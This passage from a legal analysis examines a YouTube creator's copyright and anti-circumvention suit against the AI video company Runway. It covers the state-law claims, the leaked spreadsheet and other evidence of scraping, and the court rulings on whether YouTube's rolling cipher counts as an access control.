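The Ninth Circuit relied mainly on the statute's wording. Section 1201(b) refers to protecting a "right of a copyright owner", whereas section 1201(a) refers more broadly to a work protected by copyright. The statute's examples of circumvention also include descrambling and decrypting a work, neither of which necessarily infringes copyright. The judges concluded that Congress had created a separate right against circumventing access controls.

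*MDY* binds the federal court in Los Angeles, so Gardner does not need to prove a link to infringement there. That is a considerable advantage, but Runway could still argue fair use, though with little precedent to support it. The courts in *Chamberlain* and *MDY* both left open whether fair use could excuse circumvention that would otherwise be illegal.

The position would be less certain if Gardner's case moved to New York. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in the Reddit case declined to choose between the two approaches and found that Reddit had alleged a sufficient link anyway. Gardner could probably allege one too, because downloading a video makes a copy, and the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner.

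But if a circumvention claim requires a link to infringement, Runway would have another way to raise fair use. Under the statute, a fair use is not an infringement. Runway could argue that if its training was fair, its downloading was not connected with any infringement, so section 1201(a) does not apply. Gardner could reply that the link concerns the right to copy, whether or not a defence would excuse the copying. Neither *Chamberlain* nor the Reddit ruling settles that point.

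### Does this route empty fair use?

Many people have lawful reasons to copy part of a video, such as criticising it, teaching with it or preserving it. If section 1201(a) covers YouTube's barrier and fair use is no defence, downloading a clip for one of these purposes could be illegal even though using it would not infringe copyright. Websites could then gain much more control over freely viewable material by adding a weak technical barrier. The concern extends beyond AI companies, since an earlier California dispute between two YouTubers was about clips that one of them had reused in his own videos.

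Defenders of the law reply that fair use has never guaranteed people the most convenient way to copy something. The court in *Corley* made this point about DVDs, saying a critic could point a camera at the screen. Someone who wants to discuss a YouTube video can likewise quote it, link to it or perhaps record the screen. Congress also lets the Librarian of Congress, every three years, exempt certain lawful uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. One exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities decrypt films on disc for large-scale computer analysis, but it does not cover a company training a commercial product.

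These replies are weaker for someone who needs many videos or a high-quality copy. Exemptions are narrow, people have to ask for them to be renewed, and the Librarian cannot exempt the sale of tools needed to use them. Still, courts have largely accepted the arrangement. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an argument that section 1201 violates free speech on its face because it restricts so much fair use.

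The concern about fair use is reasonable, but it is of limited help to Runway in Los Angeles, where a trial judge must follow *MDY* even if its consequences seem too broad. Runway would do better to argue that YouTube's barrier is only a copy control. Congress chose not to ban bypassing copy controls, largely to protect fair use, since someone with lawful access may have a lawful reason to make a copy.

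### Earlier attempts under state law

Another YouTube creator, David Millette, tried a different approach in August 2024. He sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, alleging that it had profited from scraping videos to build a video model, 404 Media reported. He also sued OpenAI that month over its use of YouTube videos. State-law claims like these do not require copyright registration and do not lead directly to an argument about fair use, so they must have seemed like a way to avoid both problems.

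Preemption makes this approach risky. Under Section 301 of the copyright statute, federal law displaces a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and protects rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner, such as the right to copy. Judge Stein applied this two-part test in December 2025 in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, where Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles without paying. Stein dismissed that claim because the articles were literary works and the complaint was essentially about copying them, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman. He also dismissed Ziff Davis's circumvention claim, for unrelated reasons.

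Stein was following earlier rulings on AI training by California judges, who had dismissed similar claims in *Doe v. GitHub*, over computer code, and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the visual artists' suit in which Runway is also a defendant.

Federal law preempts a state claim over an unregistered video even though the creator cannot yet sue for infringement. Most YouTube creators therefore have no practical remedy for copying under either state or federal law, which helps explain why lawyers have turned to section 1201.

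### Gardner's state-law claims

The Reddit case is the closest precedent because Reddit, like Gardner, combined circumvention claims with state claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. A state claim can survive preemption by copyright law if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement, such as a broken promise or a breach of trust. Reddit argued that circumvention made its state claims different. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge decided that both state claims were about unauthorised copying and that circumvention did not change this.

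Gardner's unjust enrichment claim will probably fail for the same reason, especially because Wolfson and Greenbaum refer in it to rights under copyright law. In *Del Madera Properties* (1987), which binds the Los Angeles court, the Ninth Circuit held that federal law displaced an unjust enrichment claim over the use of copyrightable planning documents.

The references to copyright could also weaken Gardner's state claims. If a court required a link to infringement, he would want to stress that Runway copied videos in violation of creators' exclusive rights, but the more he stressed this, the more easily Runway could argue that his state claims duplicate copyright law. In Los Angeles, where *MDY* applies, he doesn't need to show that link and can safely focus on how Runway bypassed YouTube's barrier.

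The unfair competition claim is slightly stronger because Gardner can rely on different parts of the California law. Federal copyright law may preempt the part based on "unfair" conduct, since that conduct is mainly the taking and use of videos. Deception can count as the extra element needed to avoid preemption, but Gardner's fraud argument is weak and unlikely to establish it.

Gardner's best argument is that Runway acted unlawfully by violating section 1201(a). Protection from circumvention is not among the exclusive rights of copyright owners listed in section 106. The Reddit judge allowed a civil conspiracy claim to continue because the defendants had allegedly agreed to violate section 1201. Gardner could argue that California's unfair competition law similarly provides an additional remedy for a separate federal wrong. Runway would reply that the same judge dismissed Reddit's unfair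 competition claim despite its allegations of circumvention. Gardner has some room to distinguish that ruling because Reddit brought the claim under New York common law, which lacks California's rule against unlawful business practices.

Even if this part survives preemption, it has other problems. California law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Wolfson and Greenbaum allege only that creators suffered "injury in fact", a broader term, and describe no lost sale, licence fee or advertising income. Gardner must also explain why he needs restitution when he is seeking damages under section 1203. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs in federal court cannot get restitution for past harm under the Unfair Competition Law unless ordinary legal remedies are inadequate.

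A judge is therefore likely to dismiss the unjust enrichment claim and most or all of the unfair competition claim. A contract claim based on YouTube's terms might also have been dismissed. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced claims, including contract claims, that the social media company X had brought over the scraping of public posts. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, whereas Gardner says he owns his videos. But he would also have to show that YouTube's agreement with Runway gave him a right to enforce it.

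Losing the state-law claims would make little difference to Gardner if he kept his circumvention claim. Section 1203 already allows a judge to award damages and a violator's profits, and to order a company to stop circumventing access controls.

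## The evidence that Runway took YouTube videos

The public evidence against Runway comes almost entirely from two news investigations. In July 2024 the technology news site 404 Media published a leaked Runway spreadsheet of YouTube channels, along with a former employee's account of how the company downloaded the videos. In September 2025 *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of YouTube videos in AI training collections, including a collection attributed to Runway. Gardner's lawyers cite both but add no documents or witnesses of their own.

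### The leaked spreadsheet

Samantha Cole first reported the leak in 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission*, which Gardner's complaint cites as "Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators". A former Runway employee had given the site an internal spreadsheet called "Video sourcing – Jupiter". Jupiter was Runway's code name for Gen-3.

404 Media put a copy online with employees' names removed, so other journalists could examine it. VentureBeat's *Runway faces backlash after report of copying AI video training data* counted more than 3,900 YouTube channels, while 80 Level's *Runway Scraped Thousands of YouTube Channels to Train Its Text-to-Video AI* put the number close to 5,000. Duplicate entries may explain the difference.

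The document contained 14 sheets, according to PC Gamer's *A leaked document indicates Runway's Gen-3 AI video generation tool*. They listed keywords such as "beach" and "rain" beside employees' names, and the former employee said those employees had to find matching videos or channels. A sheet on camera movement listed more than 177 accounts. Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos* reported that another sheet had 14 links to sources outside YouTube, including film piracy sites and an unauthorised archive of Studio Ghibli films. Those links are irrelevant to a claim about YouTube's barriers, but they could hurt Runway in an infringement suit.

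Runway's staff also noted what they liked about particular channels. They called one "THE HOLY GRAIL OF CAR CINEMATICS SO FAR", according to reporting by *The Atlantic* quoted in No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Nieman Lab (2025) found the tag "using a laptop" beside CNET's channel, "scrambling eggs" beside videos from *The New York Times*'s cooking channel, and "gargling" beside *Good Morning America*. Given the other tags, "gargling" was more likely an action that Runway wanted its model to depict than the AI jargon Nieman Lab took it for.

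These notes are good evidence of purpose, because in them people at Runway judged channels by their value as training material, but they do not show that anyone downloaded a file.

The spreadsheet also gave numbers of videos. Nieman Lab reported 35,000 for *Good Morning America*, 27,000 for *The Wall Street Journal*, 22,000 for CNET and 21,000 for *The Washington Post*, a total of 105,000 from four of the several thousand channels. TweakTown's *Runway busted stealing 100,000+ YouTube videos for AI training* therefore probably greatly understates how many videos were listed. It could still overstate how many Runway took, since the numbers may only record how many videos each channel had.

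### The former employee's account

The former employee told 404 Media that finding the channels had been a company-wide effort. Roth reported in *Runway ai video generator scraped youtube videos report* that Runway then gave the list of channels to a large web crawler, a program that works through web pages automatically, which downloaded their videos through proxies so that Google would not block it. According to 80 Level, the downloading software was YouTube-DL, a free open-source program for saving online videos.

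In PC Gamer's slightly different account, the employees who searched for keywords also ran the downloader. Runway would be responsible either way, but anyone questioning this witness under oath would want to establish who did the downloading and whether the witness saw it or heard about it from colleagues.

The only public evidence that directly describes Runway downloading YouTube videos is one unnamed person's account. The spreadsheet makes the account more credible, since it confirms that the source had access to internal material and that Runway was collecting channels on a large scale. YouTubers suing Nvidia have somewhat better evidence. They cite internal company communications that 404 Media also obtained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Messages that employees write while doing the work are usually more persuasive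 than one person's later recollection.

A plaintiff can rely on press reports in a complaint, but they are generally not enough at trial. The rules of evidence restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Those rules probably would not exclude the spreadsheet, because Runway's employees made it as part of their jobs and the law treats such statements as the company's own, but someone would first have to confirm that it is genuine. The law does not treat what the former employee told a reporter after leaving as Runway's own statement, so Gardner would need that person, or someone else who knew about the downloading, to testify.

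### The test with creators' names

404 Media also tested the finished model, Gen-3, by entering the names of YouTubers from the spreadsheet. When the reporters requested a video in the style of Benjamin Hardman, who films photography trips in Iceland, Gen-3 produced a video of a man who looked a lot like Hardman, taking photographs in an icy landscape, according to PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024). Entering creators' names in Gen-2, Runway's previous model, gave unrelated results such as generic men in suits, Engadget reported. The names stopped working in Gen-3 after 404 Media contacted Runway.

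The comparison with Gen-2 makes this a better test than a single lookalike would be. It suggests that Gen-3's training data included pictures or footage of these people, labelled with their names, that Gen-2's did not. But Gen-3 was also a more capable model and may have made better use of similar data.

The test also cannot show where the material came from. Runway said it had trained Gen-3 "jointly on videos and images", as Tangermann noted in *Leak Shows That Google-Funded AI Video Generator Runway Was Trained*. Well-known creators appear in photographs, interviews and reposted clips all over the internet, so the model could have learned what Hardman looks like without any files from his channel. Runway might have blocked the names to hide its training data, or as an ordinary precaution against impersonation of real people.

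Most creators could not use this test, because it works only for people whose names and faces appear together often enough for a model to connect them. Even if Gen-3 had trained on every video from a small channel, typing in the owner's name might produce a video of someone else.

### What Runway and Google have said

Runway has said very little about its training data. In June 2024, a month before the leak, the news site TechCrunch asked Germanidis where Gen-3's data came from. He said only that an in-house research team oversaw training and that Runway used "curated, internal datasets". His answer is compatible with the leak, since a spreadsheet of channels chosen by employees could be a step in making such a dataset, but also with Runway having licensed every video it used.

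Runway did not answer 404 Media's questions about the leak, or later ones from PetaPixel and Nieman Lab. VentureBeat also asked it to verify the spreadsheet. Reisner contacted eight companies for *The Atlantic*, and only Meta, Amazon and Nvidia replied, all saying they believed their use of the videos was legal. Runway's silence isn't an admission, and companies facing lawsuits often say nothing on their lawyers' advice.

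Runway has also defended AI training in a case brought by EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars and has sued Runway and others over about 104,000 images. In October 2026 Runway, Stability AI and the art site DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the training was fair use and that the models' output copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Runway could make these arguments without disclosing what it had copied, and they are not evidence of whether it took YouTube videos.

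In response to 404 Media, a Google spokesperson restated the policy that training AI on YouTube videos without permission violates the site's terms, according to People of Color in Tech (2024). The spokesperson also referred to earlier remarks by YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, who had told Bloomberg that downloading transcripts or "video bits" was a "clear violation" of the terms. Mohan said this before the leak, so it was not a finding about Runway.

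The answer helps Gardner a little on permission. If YouTube had authorised Runway to download videos, Google's spokesperson had an obvious chance to say so. But Google did not confirm that Runway had downloaded anything, and it did not immediately respond when Brittain asked about Gardner's suit.

### *The Atlantic*'s database

Reisner's investigation covered much more than Runway. Developers, universities and research organisations had shared collections of YouTube videos on sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of the collections left out the videos' titles and creators' names, but Reisner extracted the videos' unique identifiers and looked them up on YouTube, as Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explained. The complaint dates his article to 20 September 2025, but Tubefilter had reported on the investigation by 11 September.

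The Atlantic's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies* found more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels in at least 13 datasets, according to a summary of the article. Nearly 1 million were how-to videos. The datasets included almost 50,000 videos from the conference organiser TED, at least 33,000 from the BBC, and hundreds of thousands from individual creators.

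Two of the largest collections came from researchers outside Runway. Microsoft Research Asia made HD-VILA-100M, a set of about 100 million short clips from some 3.3 million videos. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made YT-Temporal-180M from about 6 million videos. Nieman Lab reported that Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap had used the Microsoft collection in research, but did not connect Runway to either collection.

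*The Atlantic*'s database lists Runway's collection separately, as "Runway Gen-3". Nieman Lab searched the database for *New York Times* videos and found 11,604 from the newspaper's main channel, more than 8,000 of them in the Runway list. They included a documentary about the Kennedy assassination and an interview with Barack Obama. The newspaper said it had not authorised any outside company to train AI on its YouTube videos. Nieman Lab did not give a total for Runway's list.

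Wolfson and Greenbaum misstate these findings when they write in the complaint that companies including Runway "unlawfully scraped 15 million videos". Reisner reported that companies had used the datasets, which does not mean that each company scraped the videos in them. Runway's share of the 15 million videos is unknown.

The same confusion might explain the lawyers' estimate of more than a million class members. The leaked spreadsheet contains at most about 5,000 channels, whereas Reisner's datasets together cover more than 2 million.

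*The Atlantic* warned users of its search tool that a video's presence in a dataset does not mean a company trained on it, since developers can leave videos out. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduced the warning, and Nieman Lab applied it to Gen-3. It is also unclear whether *The Atlantic* obtained Runway's list independently or built it from the spreadsheet 404 Media published. If it used the spreadsheet, both investigations depend on the same leak, and the second mainly makes the first's data easier to search.

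### From a list to a download

To prove the whole sequence, a creator has to show that their video was on one of Runway's lists and that Runway downloaded it, bypassed a barrier to do so, and trained a model on it.

The first is the easiest, because anyone can look up a channel in the published spreadsheet or a video in *The Atlantic*'s database. A channel entry is less precise than a video entry. It cannot cover anything the creator uploaded after Runway's crawler finished, and the crawl date is not public.

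The former employee described a crawler that went through all the channels, so Runway probably downloaded many of the listed videos. But 404 Media said it could not confirm that Runway had scraped every link or kept everything it scraped. The evidence is therefore strong for the list as a whole but weaker for any one video. Runway is more likely to have downloaded at least one video by Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer who counted more than 1,600 of his videos on the list, than one by a creator with only one or two listed.

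This gap is smaller for Runway than for some other defendants because Runway's own employees apparently compiled the list. Amazon has asked a Seattle court to dismiss a similar suit, arguing that the YouTubers had not linked it to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

Runway could still say that it got particular videos from someone else. Tubefilter suggested that companies using ready-made datasets could plausibly deny taking anything from YouTube themselves. That defence depends on whether the dataset includes the video files. Some datasets, including HD-VILA-100M, supply links and timestamps instead, so a company using them still has to get the footage, most likely from YouTube.

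Runway's records, if they still exist, should settle whether it took the videos. The crawler may have logged each file it saved, and the files may still be in storage. Google might also have records of the requests, and Gardner could demand them even though Google is not a party. But the proxies were meant to disguise where the requests came from, so Google's logs might show millions of downloads without showing that Runway made them.

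### From a download to circumvention

The evidence about Runway's method is the proxies and the downloading software. The proxies suggest that Runway expected Google to block it, which would help Gardner argue that any violation was wilful. They are weaker evidence of circumvention, because a company can use proxies to get round a limit on requests without unlocking anything.

YouTube-DL matters more because it saves videos as files, which YouTube's own player does not offer. Its source code is public, so an expert could examine old versions and explain exactly how they obtained files from YouTube on a given date. Only Runway's records could show which version its staff ran, whether they modified it and what settings they chose.

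Gardner's lawyers have made little use of this. They mention "downloading software" but do not name it, although the article they cite does. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) reports that Spagnola's suit focuses on Runway's use of a video-downloading program and alleges that the company bypassed measures controlling both access and copying. Gardner could name the program in an amended complaint without new evidence, which would partly fix the vague account of how Runway got past YouTube's barriers.

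### From a download to training

The spreadsheet's title connects the channels to Jupiter, and the employees' notes show why they wanted the videos. After going to so much trouble, Runway probably used at least some of the material. But developers routinely discard videos that are blurry, repetitive or covered in captions, and Germanidis's word "curated" suggests that Runway was somewhat selective. Proving that Gen-3 trained on a particular video would probably require the final list of files that Runway's engineers gave the model.

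A section 1201(a) claim can succeed without that list, but Gardner would need the list more if he sought Runway's profits, because Runway could argue that it earned nothing from a video it downloaded and then discarded.

### Gardner's own videos

Nothing public ties Gardner's videos to Runway. The complaint does not name his channel, so outsiders cannot reliably look for him in the spreadsheet or *The Atlantic*'s database. Searching for "David Gardner" would not help much, because the name is common and many channels do not carry their owner's name.

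Gardner's lawyers could have searched the Runway list for his videos, since they cite *The Atlantic*'s page for it. They report no match, though one would have taken only a sentence to mention. They may not have checked, or they may have checked and found nothing. They may also have found a match and left it out, but that would be odd in a complaint with so little else about him.

If Gardner were missing from the leaked spreadsheet, Runway might still have taken his videos, because it may have had other lists and the spreadsheet may not be the final version. But he would have no particular reason to think he was among the creators affected, and he might have to survive a motion to dismiss before he could search Runway's files for evidence that he was.

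Spagnola is in a better position on this point because she named her channel and counted her videos. Law360 reported that the New York judge refused to dismiss a suit against Runway, which suggests that a case over this conduct can proceed before anyone has seen the company's records. The ruling does not provide the missing evidence connecting Runway to Gardner.

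## Whether YouTube's protections control access

Gardner's main claim fails unless the barrier that Runway allegedly bypassed is an access control. Several trial judges have let similar claims about YouTube go ahead, but they had only the parties' untested descriptions of how the site works. No appeals court has ruled on the question.

### What happens when someone plays a video

Every YouTube video has two web addresses. One is for the page, which people visit and share. The other is for the file that contains the pictures and sound, and YouTube does not show it to viewers. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, took this description from record companies suing Suno, an AI music generator. YouTubers suing other companies describe the site in much the same way.

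When someone opens a video's page, YouTube sends their browser a video player and a short program. The video file's address arrives with one part scrambled. Without the viewer noticing, the browser runs the program to work out the correct value, which the court papers call a signature, and sends it to YouTube's server. The server starts sending the video only after it receives the signature. The video arrives in pieces, and the player shows the early ones while the rest are still arriving. YouTube changes the scrambling method from time to time, which is why it is called a "rolling cipher".

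Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), a brief in the YouTubers' suit against OpenAI, describes two more checks that happen during ordinary viewing. The file's address works for only one viewing session, and the player has to supply a "proof-of-origin token", data showing that the request comes from an approved player. YouTube applies other limits only when it suspects that a program is making the requests. It can then slow down or block the internet address they come from, or require the user to solve a CAPTCHA.

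On these accounts, the cipher scrambles part of the file's address, not the video itself. The statute's two examples of circumvention are descrambling a scrambled work and decrypting an encrypted one, so creators may have to rely on the broader words that follow, which include "avoid" and "bypass".

### The statutory test

Under section 1201(a)(3)(B), a measure "effectively controls access" if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can access the work. The copyright owner must also have authorised that step.

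In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the *World of Warcraft* case, the Ninth Circuit said that a measure need only provide "some degree of control" to "effectively" control access, and does not have to be "strong or circumvention-proof". Runway would therefore gain little by showing that the cipher is easy to defeat.

The cipher seems to fit most of this wording well, because a browser has to carry out a process before the server will send the video. The parties disagree mainly about what it means to gain access to "the work".

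### The argument that YouTube only limits copying

Anyone can watch most YouTube videos without paying or entering a password. The AI companies argue that a person who can watch a whole video already has access to it. In their view, YouTube's barrier only stops viewers from keeping a copy, so it is a copy control, and Congress did not ban the act of bypassing copy controls. Amazon's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) treats the YouTubers' concession that their videos are public as enough to defeat the claim.

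OpenAI makes a related argument from the wording of Section 1201(a), which refers to access to a work. Copyright law distinguishes a work from the copies that contain it. OpenAI argues that if the public can reach the work by watching it, a lock on one file does not control access to the work.

The structure of section 1201 gives this argument some force. Almost any restriction on copying could be described as a restriction on access to a copy. If courts always accepted that description, few measures would be left that people may lawfully bypass.

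The defendants also rely on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a decision by another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. Lexmark's printers exchanged a code with each toner cartridge to ensure they accepted only Lexmark's own. A competitor sold chips that imitated the code, and Lexmark claimed the chips circumvented protection for the printer's software. The court disagreed because anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly from its memory without encountering the code. The judges compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

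In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a Los Angeles judge in Gardner's district court also read section 1201(a) narrowly, to exclude technologies that permit access to a work but restrict copying, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026). Other judges in the district do not have to follow that decision.

### The argument that watching is different from getting the file

Creators reply that YouTube has no unprotected route to its videos, because every viewer goes through the cipher. Viewers don't notice it only because the player supplies the signature automatically. On this view, viewers have permission to reach a video through the player, and a company that extracts the file gains access another way.

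Their best precedent is *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), which binds the court in Los Angeles. Film studios had encrypted their discs and given the decryption keys only to licensed makers of disc players. VidAngel used other software to decrypt the discs and copy the films. It argued that the encryption could not be an access control because anyone who bought a disc could watch it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, holding that the studios' permission to decrypt the discs with a licensed player did not extend to other means. The court also said that a single measure can control both access and copying.

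*VidAngel* also weakens OpenAI's distinction between a work and a file, because people could already lawfully watch the films in that case. Ted Entertainment adds that the House committee behind section 1201(a) wrote about a person who lacks authorised access to "a copy" of a work, not just to the work.

*MDY* offers further support because the Ninth Circuit considered where each part of the game was stored. Blizzard's anti-bot software controlled access to the live game world, which players could reach only through Blizzard's servers, but not to the game's code, which players already had on their computers. YouTube's video files are on Google's servers, so they more closely resemble the live game world.

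Creators can also answer the argument about structure by pointing to *United States v. Elcom*, a 2002 California case about software that removed restrictions from e-books people had already bought. Those readers had the files, and the restrictions limited only what they could do with them. Copy controls of that kind would remain a separate category even if YouTube's cipher were an access control.

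The comparison with discs is imperfect because the studios kept their keys secret, whereas YouTube sends its program to any browser that opens the page. Streaming also sends the video's data to the viewer's computer, so downloading differs from watching partly in that the computer keeps the data. That makes the barrier look more like a control on copying than on access. But the statutory test concerns what must happen before someone reaches the work, and YouTube's server appears to send nothing until the browser supplies a signature. Given *VidAngel*, creators have the stronger argument on this point in Los Angeles.

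### *Yout v. RIAA*

The first detailed ruling on YouTube's barrier came in a lawsuit brought by Yout, a website that turns YouTube videos into files people can keep. In 2019 and 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, told Google that Yout circumvented the rolling cipher, and Google removed the site from its search results. Yout then sued, asking the court to declare its business legal.

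Judge Stefan Underhill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the suit in his *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2022). Yout, the company accused of circumvention, was the plaintiff, so it had to describe a plausible case. Underhill decided that Yout had not plausibly alleged that its service was lawful, which is narrower than finding after a trial that the service was unlawful.

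Underhill relied on dictionary definitions, under which to control something is to exercise a "restraining or directing influence" over it. He reasoned that a measure can therefore control access without preventing it. YouTube directs people to stream videos by offering no download button on the page, and a browser has to work out a signature before the stream begins. Yout pointed out that people could reach the files with a standard browser and instructions from the internet. Underhill called this a "side door" that ordinary users do not use in the ordinary course. He also rejected Yout's argument that the copyright owner must personally put the measure in place.

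Other companies have criticised the ruling for relying on the missing button. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023), a post about the software-hosting company's brief in the appeal, warned that the reasoning threatened developers. The criticism is fair, because a missing button does not require anyone to apply information or carry out a process. Udio (2025) objected that Underhill had not addressed the distinction between access controls and copy controls. He set out both categories, but in his main analysis he treated limits on downloading as limits on access with little explanation. The RIAA's notices to Google had described the cipher as protection against "unauthorized copying/downloading", which sounds like a copy control.

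The *Yout* ruling is also unreliable on the technology. Yout's complaint was vague, as Judge Underhill said, so he inferred the missing details. He took a range of numbers in the file's address to be the signature, but such a range normally just specifies which part of a file a server should send. Techdirt's *There Are All Sorts Of Problems With Ruling That YouTube Ripping Tool* (2022) ridiculed his conclusion that modifying a web address could be circumvention. A judge with better evidence might still find that the real signature controls access, but *Yout* is weak support for that finding.

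Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut. At oral argument on 5 February 2024, one judge said the case had "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. Yout argues that YouTube has no access restrictions because anyone with a browser can watch. The RIAA says this confuses watching a stream with downloading a copy, according to Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025). The outcome matters enough to AI companies that Suno and Udio filed the *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which formally supports neither side.

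The Second Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, almost three years after the argument. Its decision will bind judges in New York but not in Los Angeles. The ruling could be narrow, because Yout denied in its complaint that the videos were subject to a cipher. If the judges reject only the reasoning about the download button, plaintiffs who describe the cipher properly could continue their cases.

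### Rulings in 2026 on the rolling cipher

Judges in 2026 have generally let a case continue if the plaintiff describes the cipher. In January, Magistrate Judge DeMarchi let the claim in *Cordova v. Huneault*, the California dispute between YouTubers, go to discovery. Cordova alleged that the defendants had used a downloading tool to copy his videos and then reposted them. The defence had argued that nobody used such a tool and that screen recording could explain the copies, Slashdot reported.

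She held that measures restricting access to downloadable files are enough for a section 1201(a) claim, even if the public can watch the videos. According to Ted Entertainment, she also rejected the idea that a plaintiff must name the tool or give the date of its use. That helps Gardner, because the complaint includes neither detail.

McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, argues that the decision turns a website's design preferences into federal law. Most websites now use temporary addresses, tokens and limits on requests, so he fears treating these as access controls would make much ordinary data collection illegal. He also faults DeMarchi for not looking for a limiting principle. His concern is reasonable, though the statute contains some limits. The measure has to protect a copyrighted work, operate with the owner's authority and require an actual step before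 access.

In April, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) allowed Sony Music's claim against Udio to continue. The record companies compared YouTube's measures to DVD encryption, and Udio replied that the technologies work differently. Hellerstein found that the complaint did not explain YouTube's measures well enough to classify them or decide whether that difference mattered. He still considered the claim plausible and said Udio could renew its arguments once there was evidence.

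The decision therefore settles very little about the cipher. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the companies in the Suno case promptly sent their judge competing letters about what the decision meant.

Judge Saylor of the federal court in Massachusetts gave a much fuller explanation on 18 August. The record companies had originally sued Suno only for infringement. In May 2025, in answer to their written questions, Suno disclosed that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source programs including YT-DL and YT-DLP. The companies asked to add a section 1201(a) claim, and Suno opposed the request, arguing that the claim would fail.

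Saylor allowed the amendment. He reasoned that free viewing does not decide whether the protections control access, because what counts is the process by which people view the videos. He found it reasonable to infer that YouTube's player has to unscramble a file's address before it can play anything. He distinguished *Lexmark* because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings without the player. Screen recording would not change this, because it captures what the player shows after the player has gone through the cipher.

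Suno had argued that DVD encryption, unlike YouTube's barrier, keeps people out. Saylor replied that, by that reasoning, the encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. This is a good answer to the point that YouTube is free, but it is less convincing on secrecy, because even a free player would contain keys that the studios kept from everyone else.

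The same court applied his reasoning two days later to another suit against Suno, this time on a motion to dismiss. Judges have also let YouTubers' suits against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway go ahead. In all these cases the defendants can still dispute how the cipher works.

### Whether downloading software bypasses the cipher

Even if the cipher is an access control, Gardner has to show that Runway circumvented it. Saylor pointed out that a person who uses the authorised process without permission has not circumvented anything, and this could be Runway's strongest defence.

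He drew this rule partly from *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company got into a competitor's website with somebody else's password. The New York court held that the company had not avoided the password system, because it entered a valid password, even though it had no permission to use it. Its conduct may have been wrong in other ways, but section 1201(a) did not cover it.

Runway could say the same about YouTube-DL, the program it allegedly used. Yout, whose service relied on a version of that program, said that it read YouTube's code and worked out the signature just as a browser does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise wrote in a letter that the program "stands in place of a Web browser". If that is right, Runway could argue that it used YouTube's own process and merely lacked permission to do so.

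Creators would cite *VidAngel*, where the court stressed that only authorised players received the keys. They would argue that YouTube's player is the authorised means of watching, so a program that imitates it is unauthorised. Judge Underhill took a similar view in *Yout*. He distinguished a case in which a company had rebroadcast satellite television using ordinary receivers as their makers intended, and said that people who download from YouTube leave the normal process.

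The creators' two arguments are in tension. To show that the cipher controls access, they stress that every browser carries out the process automatically. But the more ordinary and automatic that process looks, the more easily Runway can argue that its software simply carried it out too.

Saylor left open which position was right, saying that the tools might use a key YouTube had issued, bypass the cipher altogether, or fall in a "gray area". For Runway, the answer may depend on how its version of YouTube-DL obtained the signature.

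### Requests not to scrape and systems that block scrapers

Two New York decisions about other websites help show what counts as a barrier to access. Both concern automated collection from pages that people can read for free, but the judges reached opposite results because the websites had done different things.

In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher said it had used robots.txt files to instruct OpenAI's program not to collect its articles. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, held that these files do not control access any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A program can ignore the file and reach the page without supplying any information or carrying out any process. Stein also found no circumvention, because OpenAI had allegedly ignored an instruction without disabling anything.

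He distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a robots.txt file had stopped users from viewing archived pages on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old websites. Whether a robots.txt file controls access therefore depends on what it does in practice. A website has a much better claim if it blocks a program from getting a page than if it only posts a request that the program stay away.

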